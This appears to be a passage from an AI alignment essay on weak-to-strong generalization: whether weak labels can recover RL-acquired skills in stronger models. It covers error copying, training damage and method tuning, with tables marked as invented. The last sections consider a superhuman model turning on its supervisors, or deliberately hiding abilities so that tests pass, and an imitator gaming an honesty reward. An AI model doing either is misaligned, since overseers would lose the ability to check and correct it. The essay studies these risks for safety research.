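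Penalising the imitation strategy is also difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider rewarding answers that are hard to predict or that change with the model's internal state. An imitator could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person might think the footage shows, then answering as if that situation were real. If predicting people is much simpler and faster than reporting honestly, this strategy is too.

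In the 2023 experiments, students copied some of their supervisors' errors. After plain training, their answers matched the supervisors' answers more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. Adding a reward for confident answers reduced the copying further. In a few cases, the students' answers then matched the correct answers more often than they matched the weak labels used in training.

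Pessimists can reply that those students had little practice imitating small language models, whereas a superhuman model will probably have read an enormous amount of human writing, mistakes included. The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the problem to video game emulators, which need much more powerful hardware than the old consoles they copy. On that analogy, a student can copy its supervisor exactly only once it is much stronger. The essay adds that copying would become easier if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of the supervisor's output, as will roughly be the case when the supervisors are human.

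Copying could also explain why RL-acquired skills might be harder to recover. A model learns from pretraining to predict what people say, but it may have learned through RL to find the right answer. If the labels fit both behaviours, training may bring out whichever is more prominent, as most methods did in tests by Canavan and colleagues.

An ordinary comparison would miss this, because the student would have read little text by its small supervisor. Researchers could fix that by including many of the supervisor's answers to unrelated problems in the pretraining data for every copy of the student. If recovery then fell much more on RL-acquired skills than on pretrained ones, it would support a more specific form of pessimism. If it fell equally on both, weak supervision of superhuman models would look less promising, but not because of how the skills were acquired.

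### Damage from training

Low recovery might also mean that training on weak labels damaged the skill. RL-acquired skills could be especially vulnerable if they depend on a long chain of reasoning that the labels leave out. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, recipes based on imitating worked examples lowered the models' general ability outside maths by 5 to 8 percentage points, while direct RL left it intact. A method that ran imitation and RL side by side at every step also left it intact, so imitation doesn't always cause this loss. But training on weak labels without RL might cause it even if every label were correct.

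The ceiling partly controls for this, because that model goes through the same training with correct labels. Any damage from the answer format or the number of updates should lower both scores. It can't control for damage that only wrong labels cause, but the pattern of errors can help identify it. Consider 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the supervisor gets 700 right, with invented results for two students:

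| Model | Correct where the supervisor is right (of 700) | Correct where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ceiling | 650 | 250 | 900 |
| Student that copies errors | 670 | 110 | 780 |
| Student with a damaged skill | 560 | 220 | 780 |

Both students have a PGR of 0.40. The copying student does slightly better than the ceiling where the supervisor is right, and falls short of it only where the supervisor is wrong. The damaged student falls short mostly on questions that the supervisor got right, so it can't have learned those mistakes by copying. A study that reported only PGR would not distinguish these two results.

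Experimenters can also check whether the student still solves the original problems. If its success rate has collapsed, a short run of RL with true rewards might show whether the skill is gone or only suppressed. If the student recovers the skill faster than the base model first learned it, that would suggest the skill survived.

Damage would still be a practical problem for anyone using weak labels, and pessimists could fairly count it against plain training. But it would not show that the skill is hard to elicit by other means, since rewarding the student's own attempts, training for fewer steps or updating only part of the model might avoid the damage.

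### Gaps that better methods close

The pessimistic reading can mean either that present methods will disappoint or that no method using weak labels will work. If plain training recovers less on RL-acquired skills and a better method then removes the difference, that refutes only the second claim. The labels would have contained enough information all along, as an optimist would say, but plain training would still have failed as a pessimist predicted, and someone would have had to notice the failure in order to fix it.

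How the researchers found the fix matters more than whether it works on the skills they used to develop it. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues ran could check their scores against the correct answers without limit, but people supervising a superhuman model won't have those answers. The same kind of method brought no clear gain in the production trial, which shows how much of the benefit can be lost when the model and data change.

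A fairer test would develop a method on pretrained skills, fix every setting, and then apply it to RL-acquired skills that nobody had used in development. These invented results show why:

| Method | PGR, pretrained skills | PGR, RL-acquired skills | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Better method, tuned on both sets of skills | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Better method, tuned on pretrained skills only | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

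The method tuned on both sets seems to have solved the problem. When tuned only on the pretrained skills, it reaches a PGR of 0.90 on those skills but 0.65 on the RL-acquired ones, and its developers would have seen only the 0.90. Recovery on the RL-acquired skills has more than doubled, which is real progress, but the shortfall is as large as before. This pattern would most support the claim that present results overstate future ones. If the shortfall instead disappeared without any tuning on RL-acquired skills, the original gap should be treated as weak evidence for that claim.

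### From the experiment to a superhuman model

Using weak supervision where nobody can check the result requires what *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith on generalization". The essay, a commentary by one of the 2023 paper's contributors, warns that a superhuman model would probably know when its supervisors were taking that leap and that this would be a natural moment to turn on them. A student in the proposed test has no such opportunity, or at least the experimenters can check its answers. If a model deliberately hid an ability, recovery could look good in every test and fail in use. Ansh sees no clear way to be confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on such a model.

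The essay also gives a rough idea of how much poor recovery would matter. It suggests aiming at models up to 10,000 times beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute, or four factors of ten. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of those factors, and the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover one or two more. That leaves one or two for scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge a model's work. If weak labels recovered nothing from RL-acquired skills, scalable oversight would have to cover two or three. The estimate is an educated guess, and it predates the growth of RL, which can make a model more capable without more pretraining.

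Weak-to-strong training could still help people check a model they had trained another way. The essay proposes training a copy of the model on human labels and comparing its claims with the original's, so that people can look more closely where the two disagree. But if the copy recovered only human-level judgment on RL-acquired skills, it would tend to approve the same subtle mistakes that people do.
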